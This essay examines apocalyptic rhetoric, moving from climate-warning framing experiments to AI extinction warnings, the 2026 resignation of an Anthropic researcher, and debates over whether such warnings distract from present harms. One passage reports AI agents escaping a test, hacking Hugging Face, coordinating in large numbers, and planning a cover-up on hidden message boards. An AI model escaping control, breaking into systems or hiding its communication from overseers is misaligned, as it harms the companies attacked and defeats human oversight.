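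Foust and Murphy did not test any of this on readers. Their main evidence that tragic framing fails was that the United States did very little about emissions during the decade they studied. But readers saw comic articles in that decade too, so the inaction counts against both framings, and it had many other possible causes. Advice about framing also helps only when the evidence supports more than one wording. A scientist who thinks that an ice sheet really has a point of no return cannot honestly change "will" to "could" because it sounds more encouraging.

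### Do dire warnings backfire?

Psychologists have since tested dire messages on real audiences. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, proposed that such messages might increase disbelief because forecasts of terrible consequences threaten many people's sense that the world is just, orderly and stable. The easiest way to protect that sense is to doubt the forecast.

In one of their two experiments, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, the researchers recruited 45 people online. Half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. The exercise was meant to temporarily strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. The participants also watched videos about global warming and answered questions about how solid they thought the evidence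 was.

Across the two experiments, people with a strong belief in a just world became more skeptical after a dire message that offered no solution, and less skeptical after one that did. People with a weak belief showed neither effect. This is almost exactly what Foust and Murphy would have predicted, since the same frightening facts raised or lowered skepticism depending on whether the message gave the audience a way to change the outcome.

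With about 22 people each, the groups were too small to reliably detect a difference of less than roughly 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Messages rarely have an effect that large. When a study this small does find an effect, that effect is probably exaggerated or due to chance. Ten years later, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Feinberg, Willer, Abeles and colleagues called the original studies underpowered and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people.

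Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reached a milder conclusion in *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), after asking people in Britain how they responded to images of climate change. Frightening images caught their attention and made the issue seem important, but tended to leave them feeling distant from it or powerless. This supports the critics' worry about agency, but not the stronger claim that fear makes people reject the science.

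The largest body of evidence on fear counts against that stronger claim. In *Appealing to Fear*, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which places the average recipient ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do, and Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which fear backfired. But many of these experiments concerned health, where a frightened person can get a vaccination, and nobody can do anything as simple and complete about the climate.

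Results on climate messages have been less stable. In 2018, Skurka and three colleagues found that a threatening message made people see more risk in climate change and intend to do more about it, and that a humorous message also increased their intentions. The team repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, but neither main effect reappeared. *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications, lists the outcome as mixed because humor still affected how 18- to 21-year-olds saw the risk. These results give little support to the hope that humor will work where fear fails.

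The broadest test is Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. The team tested 11 interventions on 59,508 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023, according to the data description, *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*. One intervention gave people dire information meant to arouse negative emotions. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that this raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 percent, more than any other intervention did. The best intervention for increasing support for climate policy was having people write a letter to a member of a future generation about what they were doing for the climate. None of the interventions increased the effort people put into a task that got trees planted.

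Dire warnings ranked first at getting people to spread the message, which suggests that they do not generally provoke denial. But sharing a post takes a few seconds and, like handing out the Millerites' tracts, shows little about what people would give up because of the warning.

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, found the same gap between opinions and costly behavior. They first repeated three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that these persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. According to a summary of the megastudy, telling people how widely scientists agree raised belief in climate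 change by about 3 points, more than any other message, and cut donations by about 4. The experiment was not designed to show why donations fell, but an appeal to authority may convince people that a problem is real and also leave them thinking that somebody competent is dealing with it.

In the same study, Voelkel and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans responded to the messages in much the same way. Foust and Murphy thought that tragic framing forces readers to take sides, but this result counts against the idea that one message will polarize the parties. It is weaker evidence about what happens over ten years, when people also hear what their own politicians and favorite broadcasters say about the message.

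### The belief that action can work

The critics' advice about agency has held up better than their advice about fear. Fear can persuade people that a danger is serious, but it gives them no reason to think that a petition or a march would reduce it. People who see no way to reduce a serious danger can still reduce their fear, by thinking about other things or deciding that the experts are exaggerating. They lack what psychologists call collective efficacy, the confidence that a group can succeed if its members act together.

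*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 interventions among 31,324 US residents. The most consistently effective one told people that a campaign group, the Sunrise Movement, had helped advance climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act. It also promised that taking part would make them happier and asked them to write about similar experiences of their own. People who received this message scored 10 percentage points (0.30 standard deviations) higher on public advocacy than those who received none. Public advocacy included signing up for a newsletter and committing to attend a march. They also scored 6 points (0.16 standard deviations) higher on political advocacy. Follow-up studies suggested that the main cause was a stronger belief that action works, although the promise of good feelings mattered too.

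This is good evidence for telling people that they can succeed. It is weaker evidence for combining that message with a catastrophe, because the winning text focused on victories. Another intervention combined the two. It described rising seas, stronger hurricanes and droughts that would harm the poor most, followed by a question about whether climate action would make the world fairer. It did not rank first on any of the four main outcomes.

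One result is awkward for Foust and Murphy's argument. An intervention about purity described America's landscapes as sacred and called on people to fight what was "tainting our lands before it is too late". It warned that failure would leave a blemish on the nation's history. Foust and Murphy would have approved of its appeal to conservative values but presumably not of its deadline. The intervention raised financial advocacy (donations and promises to leave banks that fund fossil fuels) by 6 points overall and by 7 among Republicans, while most of the other interventions had little effect on them.

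The talk of pollution and guilt is familiar from Burke, but the text has no scapegoat. It says that "we" are causing the earth to warm, which is closer to what Burke called mortification. So an audience can accept a lot of tragic language, at least when the blame falls on everyone.

Goldwert and colleagues also measured two behaviors, donating money and writing to members of Congress. The purity message increased real donations, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Voelkel and colleagues that no message did. Goldwert's participants also had to write about the purity of the natural world, which may have involved them more than reading a short text would have. The intervention that most increased letters to Congress presented conservation as patriotic. It raised the odds of writing by 27 percent, which would raise the share of people who wrote from 41 percent to about 47 percent.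 It is unknown whether these effects lasted, because only a quarter of participants replied when the team contacted them again after two weeks.

### A label that discredits

An experiment can test how a warning affects an audience, but not whether it is fair to call the warning "apocalyptic." In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, Ben Jones (2022) argues that scholars apply the word far too loosely to nonreligious ideas. He revives two objections from the 1960s that most scholars have ignored.

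The objections were a response to scholars who saw hidden religion in modern politics. In 1938 Eric Voegelin argued that fascist and totalitarian movements gave people the hope of perfection they had once found in faith. Karl Löwith traced the modern belief in progress to the Jewish and Christian idea that history is moving toward a goal. The historian Norman Cohn ended his 1957 book on violent medieval sects by comparing the sects with communists.

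The political theorist Judith Shklar replied in 1965 that such comparisons obscured more than they explained. Communists promised a better society but not eternal salvation, and she thought no belief could be called millennial without it. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg pointed out in 1966 that in Christian prophecy God intervenes in history from outside, whereas someone who believes in progress expects more of what is already happening. He also complained that people used these comparisons to discredit political ideas, because an idea described as religion in disguise looks illegitimate before anyone has examined it.

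Jones finds both faults in recent work. In one of his examples, President George W. Bush said in an October 2001 speech on the bombing of Afghanistan that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". The scholars Bruce Lincoln and Alison McQueen both heard an allusion to a passage in Revelation where the powerful hide in caves from God's anger. Jones thinks Bush more likely mentioned caves because the Taliban were hiding in them. He cites John Gray's *Black Mass* as an example of using the label "apocalyptic" as a weapon. The book finds apocalyptic belief in Jacobins, Bolsheviks, Nazis, neoconservatives and almost everyone who supported the Iraq War.

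The underlying mistake is a familiar one in logic. A text influenced by religious prophecy will probably contain images of catastrophe, but the presence of such images doesn't prove that they came from prophecy, just as a wet driveway doesn't prove that it rained, since a sprinkler could have wet it. Writers can also learn about catastrophe from wars. Thomas Hobbes, whose account of life without government McQueen reads as a secular apocalypse, had translated a history of a war.

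Jones therefore proposes speaking of secular apocalyptic thought only when a thinker explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas. Friedrich Engels qualifies, because he was an atheist who praised Thomas Müntzer, an apocalyptic preacher of the Reformation. Jones admits that this rule will miss some real cases of influence. In those cases, he says, a scholar may point out the resemblance but should not claim to know where it came from.

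Foust and Murphy's study passes part of this test. They can show that an article about ice sheets has the same plot as a prophecy without proving that the journalist had Revelation in mind. They would need Jones's kind of evidence only to claim that the journalist inherited the plot. Blumenberg's complaint is harder to answer, because many people hear "apocalyptic" as a polite word for "irrational", however carefully a scholar defines it. A critic can reduce this misunderstanding by naming the features a text has, such as a fated ending or a deadline, and by making clear that an accurate warning could have them too.

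### Whether the form tells us anything about truth

Many people treat the resemblance between warnings about AI and older stories as a reason to disbelieve the warnings. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, notes the similarities and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a story can express an old anxiety and also be correct. Only evidence about AI could show whether the warnings are correct.

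An argument from past failures is at least based on what happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts fear of AI at the end of a series of predicted collapses that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Such a list is a fair reason to ask for good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were unjustified. Suppose that four independent dangers each had a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilization. There would be about a two-in-three chance that none of them did, and people would then remember four false alarms even though every warning had been justified. Some dangers also pass because people act on the warning.

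A student of philosophy and religion made a more careful version of the argument in an essay for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 10 percent from AI and 0.1 percent from climate change. The student argued that Ord had his priorities wrong, because predictions of AI catastrophe resemble those of evangelical Christians more than those of climate scientists.

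Part of the case is a comparison of track records. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and 10 closely matched the amount that followed. AI research, by contrast, had a history of disappointment. A British report in 1973 found that 25 years of high hopes had produced little, and a Japanese project that cost $850 million ended quietly in 1992. This comparison is useful, but the AI failures were premature promises of success. They are a reason to distrust predicted dates, but much weaker evidence about whether a very capable system would be dangerous. They are also decades old, and AI systems can now do much that those projects could not.

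The essay also says that climate scientists project forward causes that everyone can already observe, while evangelicals and AI researchers both expect a sudden break in history. This is close to Blumenberg's distinction, but by that distinction AI belongs with climate science. The usual argument for AI catastrophe starts with companies training systems whose goals they cannot reliably set, and a skeptic can challenge each step after that. It involves no intervention from outside history. Events can also break with the past, as the arrival of the Spanish did for the Aztecs, so predicting such a break isn't a sign of error. Scientists first proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone had measured the warming, and someone applying the essay's distinction strictly at the time might have classed them as prophets.

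Finally, the essay draws on Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who compares hopes of uploading human minds into machines with the Christian hope of a new and glorified body. Under Jones's rule, the comparison is evidence of influence only if the AI writers mention the religious source. Even then, it would explain why the idea appeals to people without settling whether it is true. The student was 95 percent sure of the parallels but, rightly it seems, uncertain how much they should lower anyone's confidence in the claims.

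Listeners can still use the form of a warning to judge how carefully to check it, because they may share the longing for the end that Berger saw in Miller. *Dreaming of the end of the world* suspects that some people enjoy predictions of climate breakdown in this way, but it finds nothing similar among the scientists who make them. Well-funded opponents scrutinize their work, and some of the scientists are afraid enough to decide not to have children. That decision shows only that they are sincere, as many Millerites were. The scrutiny is better evidence for their warnings, because hostile experts had a strong motive to find mistakes. O'Leary thought that listeners might lose their judgment when told that disaster is near, but also that they might dismiss a real threat because it sounds like an old prophecy.

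### From climate to AI

Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, treats warnings about climate change and AI as two uses of one script. Speakers in both cases present a future catastrophe as inevitable and yet avoidable if people act now. This apparent contradiction matches the sentence form that Foust and Murphy found in the newspapers they studied, in which a certain ending has a condition attached. Mascareño thinks the script is good at getting attention, money and political action, but that it also simplifies complicated causes, pushes other possible futures out of view and encourages people to perform rituals where they need explanations.

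The script should work differently for AI than for global warming. Almost everyone in a rich country has contributed to warming, while a small number of companies build the most advanced AI, so a speaker who wants villains will find them much more easily in AI. Climate scientists can also point to warming that has already happened. Someone who warns of AI catastrophe has to argue from smaller incidents and from reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, so the argument depends more on the speaker's authority.

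For the AI debate, the theory yields six predictions:

1. Warnings that offer a believable way to change the ending will lead more people to act than warnings that treat it as settled. Foust and Murphy made this prediction about climate, and the results of Goldwert and colleagues support it there.
2. Warnings that present AI developers as evil will unite people who already distrust them and make the developers fight back. This is an inference from Burke's account of the scapegoat.
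3. A speaker who names a year will lose authority with outsiders if it passes quietly, while committed followers revise the prediction. O'Leary drew the first part from the Millerites' failure, and what the Millerites did next suggests the second. It is an inference that the same will happen to AI forecasters, who often give odds instead of a fixed date.
4. Opponents will attack the standing of the people giving the warning as well as their evidence. Foust and Murphy observed this when skeptics called climate scientists alarmists. The extension to AI is an inference, and the attacks should be fiercer where experts disagree more.
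5. Opponents will answer with catastrophes of their own, in which the people giving the warning are the real danger. This too is an inference from Burke, and none of the climate experiments tested it.
6. Campaigners who gain influence will begin to describe the future as open, and those whose proposals keep failing will describe it as fated. This is O'Leary's own claim about religious movements, carried over to AI.

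## Warnings from AI insiders, 2023 and 2026

William Miller's readers could check his calculation of the date of the Second Coming against the Bible, but hardly anyone can check a claim about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so most people have to decide whom to believe. The people who know most about such systems usually work for the companies that build them, which means they also have the most money at stake. Many of these insiders signed a public warning in 2023, and one warned the public by quitting his job in 2026.

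### Two documents and their signatures

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the signatories. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, quotes their warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and their complaint about an "out-of-control" race between companies. They asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and they gave reasons that a reader could dispute. The letter was close to Burke's comic frame because the signatories blamed a race rather than wicked people and thought the companies could still stop.

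In May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) lists researchers, academics, investors and the heads of the major AI companies among the signatories.

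The sentence does not explain how AI could kill everyone, when it might happen, who would be at fault or what anybody should do. It leaves out two of O'Leary's topics, evil and time, and depends entirely on the authority of the names attached to it. The implied argument is roughly that these people understand AI better than the reader does and still think it could kill everyone, even though many of them would lose money if governments restricted it, so the reader should take the possibility seriously.

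Appealing to expert signatures is a reasonable way to argue, and people do much the same when they accept a doctor's diagnosis. But a list of names contains no reasoning for readers to examine. A brief statement also hides disagreement, since someone who expects extinction within five years and someone who gives it a one percent chance this century could both sign it. And because AI researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, several hundred signatures may represent far fewer independent judgments.

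Signing a warning also commits the signer to little. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the May statement and went on building more powerful systems. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes the CNN journalist Catherine Thorbecke, who noticed that executives were warning of extinction "while also racing to invest in and deploy this technology". Musk told an interviewer in April 2023 that AI might destroy civilization, and also said that he wanted to build a rival to Microsoft's and Google's systems.

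### How Americans responded to the sentence

The research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the May statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample the same question and had them explain their answers. About 31 percent of this sample disagreed. The researchers sorted the objections by theme, and one answer could fall under more than one theme.

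| Objection | Share of those who disagreed | One respondent's words |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
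| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "they don't experience actual emotion" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

Only two people, or 0.6 percent, objected that AI has no body, so the percentages come from roughly 330 answers.

The signatories had mentioned pandemics and nuclear war to convey how serious they thought the danger was. Many of those who disagreed objected to that comparison. Many also named climate change as more urgent, and younger people were more likely than older ones to put other priorities first (43 percent versus 28 percent). Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke backlash, but adds that someone can reject the ranking and still want governments to reduce the risk.

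An argument might have answered some other objections. One person did not see why people couldn't just shut the computer off. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. People who fear AI catastrophe have replies to both, such as the argument that a capable system would have reason to resist a shutdown. Readers can't learn these replies from the sentence or from a famous scientist's name.

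The theory predicts that opponents will attack the standing of the people who give a warning, but in this survey they mostly didn't. No theme in the responses concerns distrust of the signatories, and the closest is the small group who blamed science fiction. Perhaps attacks on standing come mainly from people who argue in public, or perhaps respondents were thinking about the sentence, not its signatories. The survey also can't show how much of the agreement came from the names, which would require comparing people who knew who had signed with people who didn't. The names probably influence some audiences more than others, since in message tests executives' warnings moved liberals more than conservatives.

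### The prophet's role

The media scholar Lagerkvist, the Hebrew Bible scholar Scheuer and the philosopher Coeckelbergh try to explain where AI leaders get their authority. They propose that speakers and audiences share a "prophetic memory", a stock of speech patterns and habits that comes from the biblical prophets and that people use without noticing. An audience can recognize an executive in the role of prophet even if the executive never mentions scripture or doesn't know it.

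The Hebrew prophets spoke in times of crisis and announced both doom and rescue. Altman wrote in February 2022 that people could colonize space and cure every disease, and signed the extinction statement 15 months later. Two of the Hebrew titles for a prophet come from verbs meaning "to see", and interviewers ask Altman what he sees coming. Lagerkvist and colleagues compare the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who denies being a prophet, with Amos, who also denied it but prophesied anyway. They also compare Harari's fear that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" with Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light.

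Biblical prophets claimed to speak for God, and AI leaders speak from technical knowledge that most people lack, so outsiders cannot inspect either source. Lagerkvist and colleagues add that a prophet's arrival was a hopeful sign even when he announced disaster, because it meant God still cared enough to warn people. They think AI leaders reassure audiences in a similar way. At Davos in 2024, Altman admitted that his company felt nervous too, but he also offered it as the one to handle the danger, saying "we believe that we can manage through it".

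The evidence for a specifically biblical memory is weak. Lagerkvist and colleagues searched for statements that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "doomsday", so they were almost certain to find apocalyptic speech. Altman's "we'll see in the coming years" is an ordinary way to talk about the future. Lagerkvist and colleagues concede this and reply that it matters who is talking. But if claiming to foresee the future and denying being a prophet both count as signs of prophecy, it is hard to imagine what a speaker could say that would count against the theory. The researchers also acknowledge that none of their speakers refers to the biblical tradition. Under Ben Jones's rule for secular apocalyptic thought, the biblical influence therefore remains a conjecture.

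Their more useful observation, which doesn't depend on the Bible, is that journalists, investors and politicians ask a handful of executives to foretell the future and then treat the answers as knowledge.

The comparison with Amos also suits an employee who quits a company and denounces it more than it suits a chief executive. Amos was not in charge of anything, and he brought unwelcome news to a kingdom whose leaders told him to go home.

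### A resignation and an admission

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

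Much of Coxon's warning was testimony about his colleagues. He wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately". He complained that safety work is inadequate under the pressure of the race, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not accuse anyone of faking that work. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure would lead it to do later.

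So Coxon revealed no secret misconduct, and people had to decide whether he meant what he said. The cost of leaving helped persuade them. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and Coxon left after four. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Economists call such an act a costly signal, because a person who did not believe the claim would be much less likely to give up the shares.

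It is hard to say how much money Coxon gave up. When Anthropic went public that November, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million each. Founders and early employees must hold far more than that, and someone hired as recently as Coxon would have held far less. Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI, so he stood to gain from his own warning if warnings of extinction raise the value of AI companies generally.

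Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

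Hubinger kept his job, so his authority came instead from admitting something that damaged his own interests. Courts give extra weight to such statements because people seldom lie in ways that harm themselves. About ten weeks before his employer offered its shares to the public, he admitted that his own team had not solved the problem it exists to solve. The same claim from an outside critic would have persuaded far fewer people. The admission also confirmed Coxon's testimony about what insiders believed, which only insiders could confirm.

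Hubinger's "we" also affects the frame, because Burke's tragic sequence moves guilt onto a scapegoat, while someone who confesses keeps at least some of it. Coxon too described Anthropic's staff as people who understand the stakes and are "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. That is close to Burke's picture of people as mistaken, not evil. But Hubinger's confession is incomplete, since a person who confesses usually promises to stop and Hubinger did not.

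Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, compared the two men's writing and found that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei proposed slowing down without halting training. By agreeing, Amodei got credit for candor and kept control of the decision, much as Altman had at Davos.

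Other researchers had resigned over safety, with far less effect. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 reached about 6 million people, while Coxon's had 169 million views within five days. Paddo thinks the difference came from colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account, including two more Anthropic researchers who called it "broadly accurate". Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues instead that the message was old and people had finally become scared enough to believe it. Coxon had also given an interview to *The Wall Street Journal*, which published its story 18 minutes before his first post. All three factors probably helped, and we can't tell from a single case which mattered most.

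This time opponents did attack the speaker's standing, as the theory predicts. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Bremmer had the length of Coxon's time at Anthropic wrong and ignored Coxon's years at OpenAI. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, made nearly the opposite complaint, that Coxon had been in the industry long enough to share its delusions. No insider could satisfy both critics, because anyone who works in the industry long enough to know it well is also exposed to what colleagues believe.

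The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against false claims about his career. He accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think, but denied that this made Coxon an expert on everything he predicted. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complained that the press missed this distinction and assumed that people who make a technology must know best where it leads. A pretraining researcher knows things that outsiders don't, such as how fast the models are improving. But whether a superintelligence would kill everyone also depends on how it would behave and how governments would respond, and Coxon's job gave him no special knowledge of either.

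Another criticism, made by Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, was that Coxon never answered the most essential question of what people should do. This is a little unfair, since Coxon had suggested a temporary ban. But individual readers cannot impose one, and the climate experiments suggest that a frightening message is more effective when it also persuades people that their own action can work. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had more power to respond, said the next day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

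### Whether fear sells the product

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting people to call it one. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, replied that a warning can raise alarm and still be advertising. AI companies need investors to believe that they own the most powerful technology in history, and saying that it could wipe out civilization makes it sound that powerful. In Serazio's view, Coxon's and Amodei's warnings help sell AI whether or not the two men intend it.

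Coxon's lost shares do not refute this claim, because it is about effects, and a sincere warning could raise a company's value just as well as a cynical one. But the evidence for the effect is weak. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, so the companies do not seem to think that warnings of extinction attract consumers. Investors may respond differently. Lennard, a harsh critic of the industry, mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, but two months later investors bought Anthropic's shares. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a trillion-dollar public company that had built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. The sale shows that this fear did not keep investors away, but not that it attracted them.

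Lagerkvist and colleagues also observe that apocalyptic stories seem to attract investment in AI rather than discourage it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation. After seeing what ChatGPT could do, some people invested in AI and others began to worry about where it was heading.

A speaker who gains from a claim may still believe it, and it may be true. A dentist's fees show what he gains by recommending fillings, and the advice he gives his own children may show whether he is sincere, but somebody has to examine the tooth to find out whether it has a cavity. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's admission are good evidence that both men meant what they said. They are much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because sincere experts can make the same mistake.

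In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an essay in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) tries to supply the missing kind of evidence. He argues that insiders are sincere, but he begins with what AI systems had done that summer. In July, OpenAI reported that some of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Independent investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack. The agents had planned the hack, and then a cover-up, on hidden message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had broken into other companies. Futrelle concludes that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

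Unlike resignations, these incidents are direct evidence about whether the warnings are true. They show that agents can escape a test, work together and hide what they are doing, abilities that some skeptics had dismissed as science fiction, but not that such agents could defeat every human attempt to stop them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt that the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an expert's impression of how much is left, which nobody has a way to measure.

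### Whether extinction talk hides present harms

Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid the harms that AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious because the September warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. This criticism predates Coxon's posts. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that passage.

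*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks this charge into steps. Talk of extinction would first have to produce some effect, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for certain people, and that effect would then have to draw attention away from present harms. Showing that executives benefit from the talk does not prove the second step, since a company can attract investors and still face lawsuits over what its chatbot told a teenager.

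Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts ordinary readers from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

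Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the May and June experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June.

The same headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which they should have done if the distraction charge were right. In February they slightly raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause such harms, by 0.18 points. The strongest evidence for the critics came in May, when people's rating of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, that fall just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.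 In June, a larger sample showed a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely.

People in every group also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, and reading about extinction did not seem to change that. In a University of Zurich summary of the research, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present ones. The result fits Rethink Priorities' finding that many of the Americans who rejected the 2023 statement wanted to deal with nearer problems first.

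The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes its readers forget about bias or lost jobs. They do not test the effect of reading such articles every day for a month, or Lennard's main charge, which concerns the people who decide what to regulate and investigate. Newspapers and legislatures have limited staff and time, so they could neglect present harms even if everyone in the public still cared about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

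The events of September 2026 complicate the division between present and future harms. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already done damage, so a law requiring better control of AI agents would address both a present harm and a possible cause of extinction. The two concerns compete more directly when they need different remedies. Limits on pollution from data centers, for example, would do nothing to control a superintelligence. Researchers could test Lennard's charge in that case by counting the hearings, bills and news stories about data centers before and after Coxon resigned.

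## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and AI 2027

The one-sentence statement of 2023 had no plot, and two texts from 2025 supply much of what it left out. *AI 2027*, which five forecasters and writers put online in April, follows an imaginary company month by month until its AI kills almost everyone, and includes a second ending in which this doesn't happen. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, and Soares is its president.

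*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *AI 2027* agree about much of the danger but differ on timing and outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts a single ending and gives no date, while *AI 2027* has a year in its title and two endings.

### The "if" in the title

Yudkowsky and Soares state their thesis in one sentence of their introduction, quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "If any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" with anything like today's techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

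The deaths depend on someone building a superintelligence and doing it in roughly the present way. If both conditions are met, the deaths follow without a "could" or a "may". Foust and Murphy found the same conditional form in newspaper sentences about melting ice, and counted it as a mixture of the tragic and comic versions. Soares also used it when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all, repeating both conditions before he said yes.

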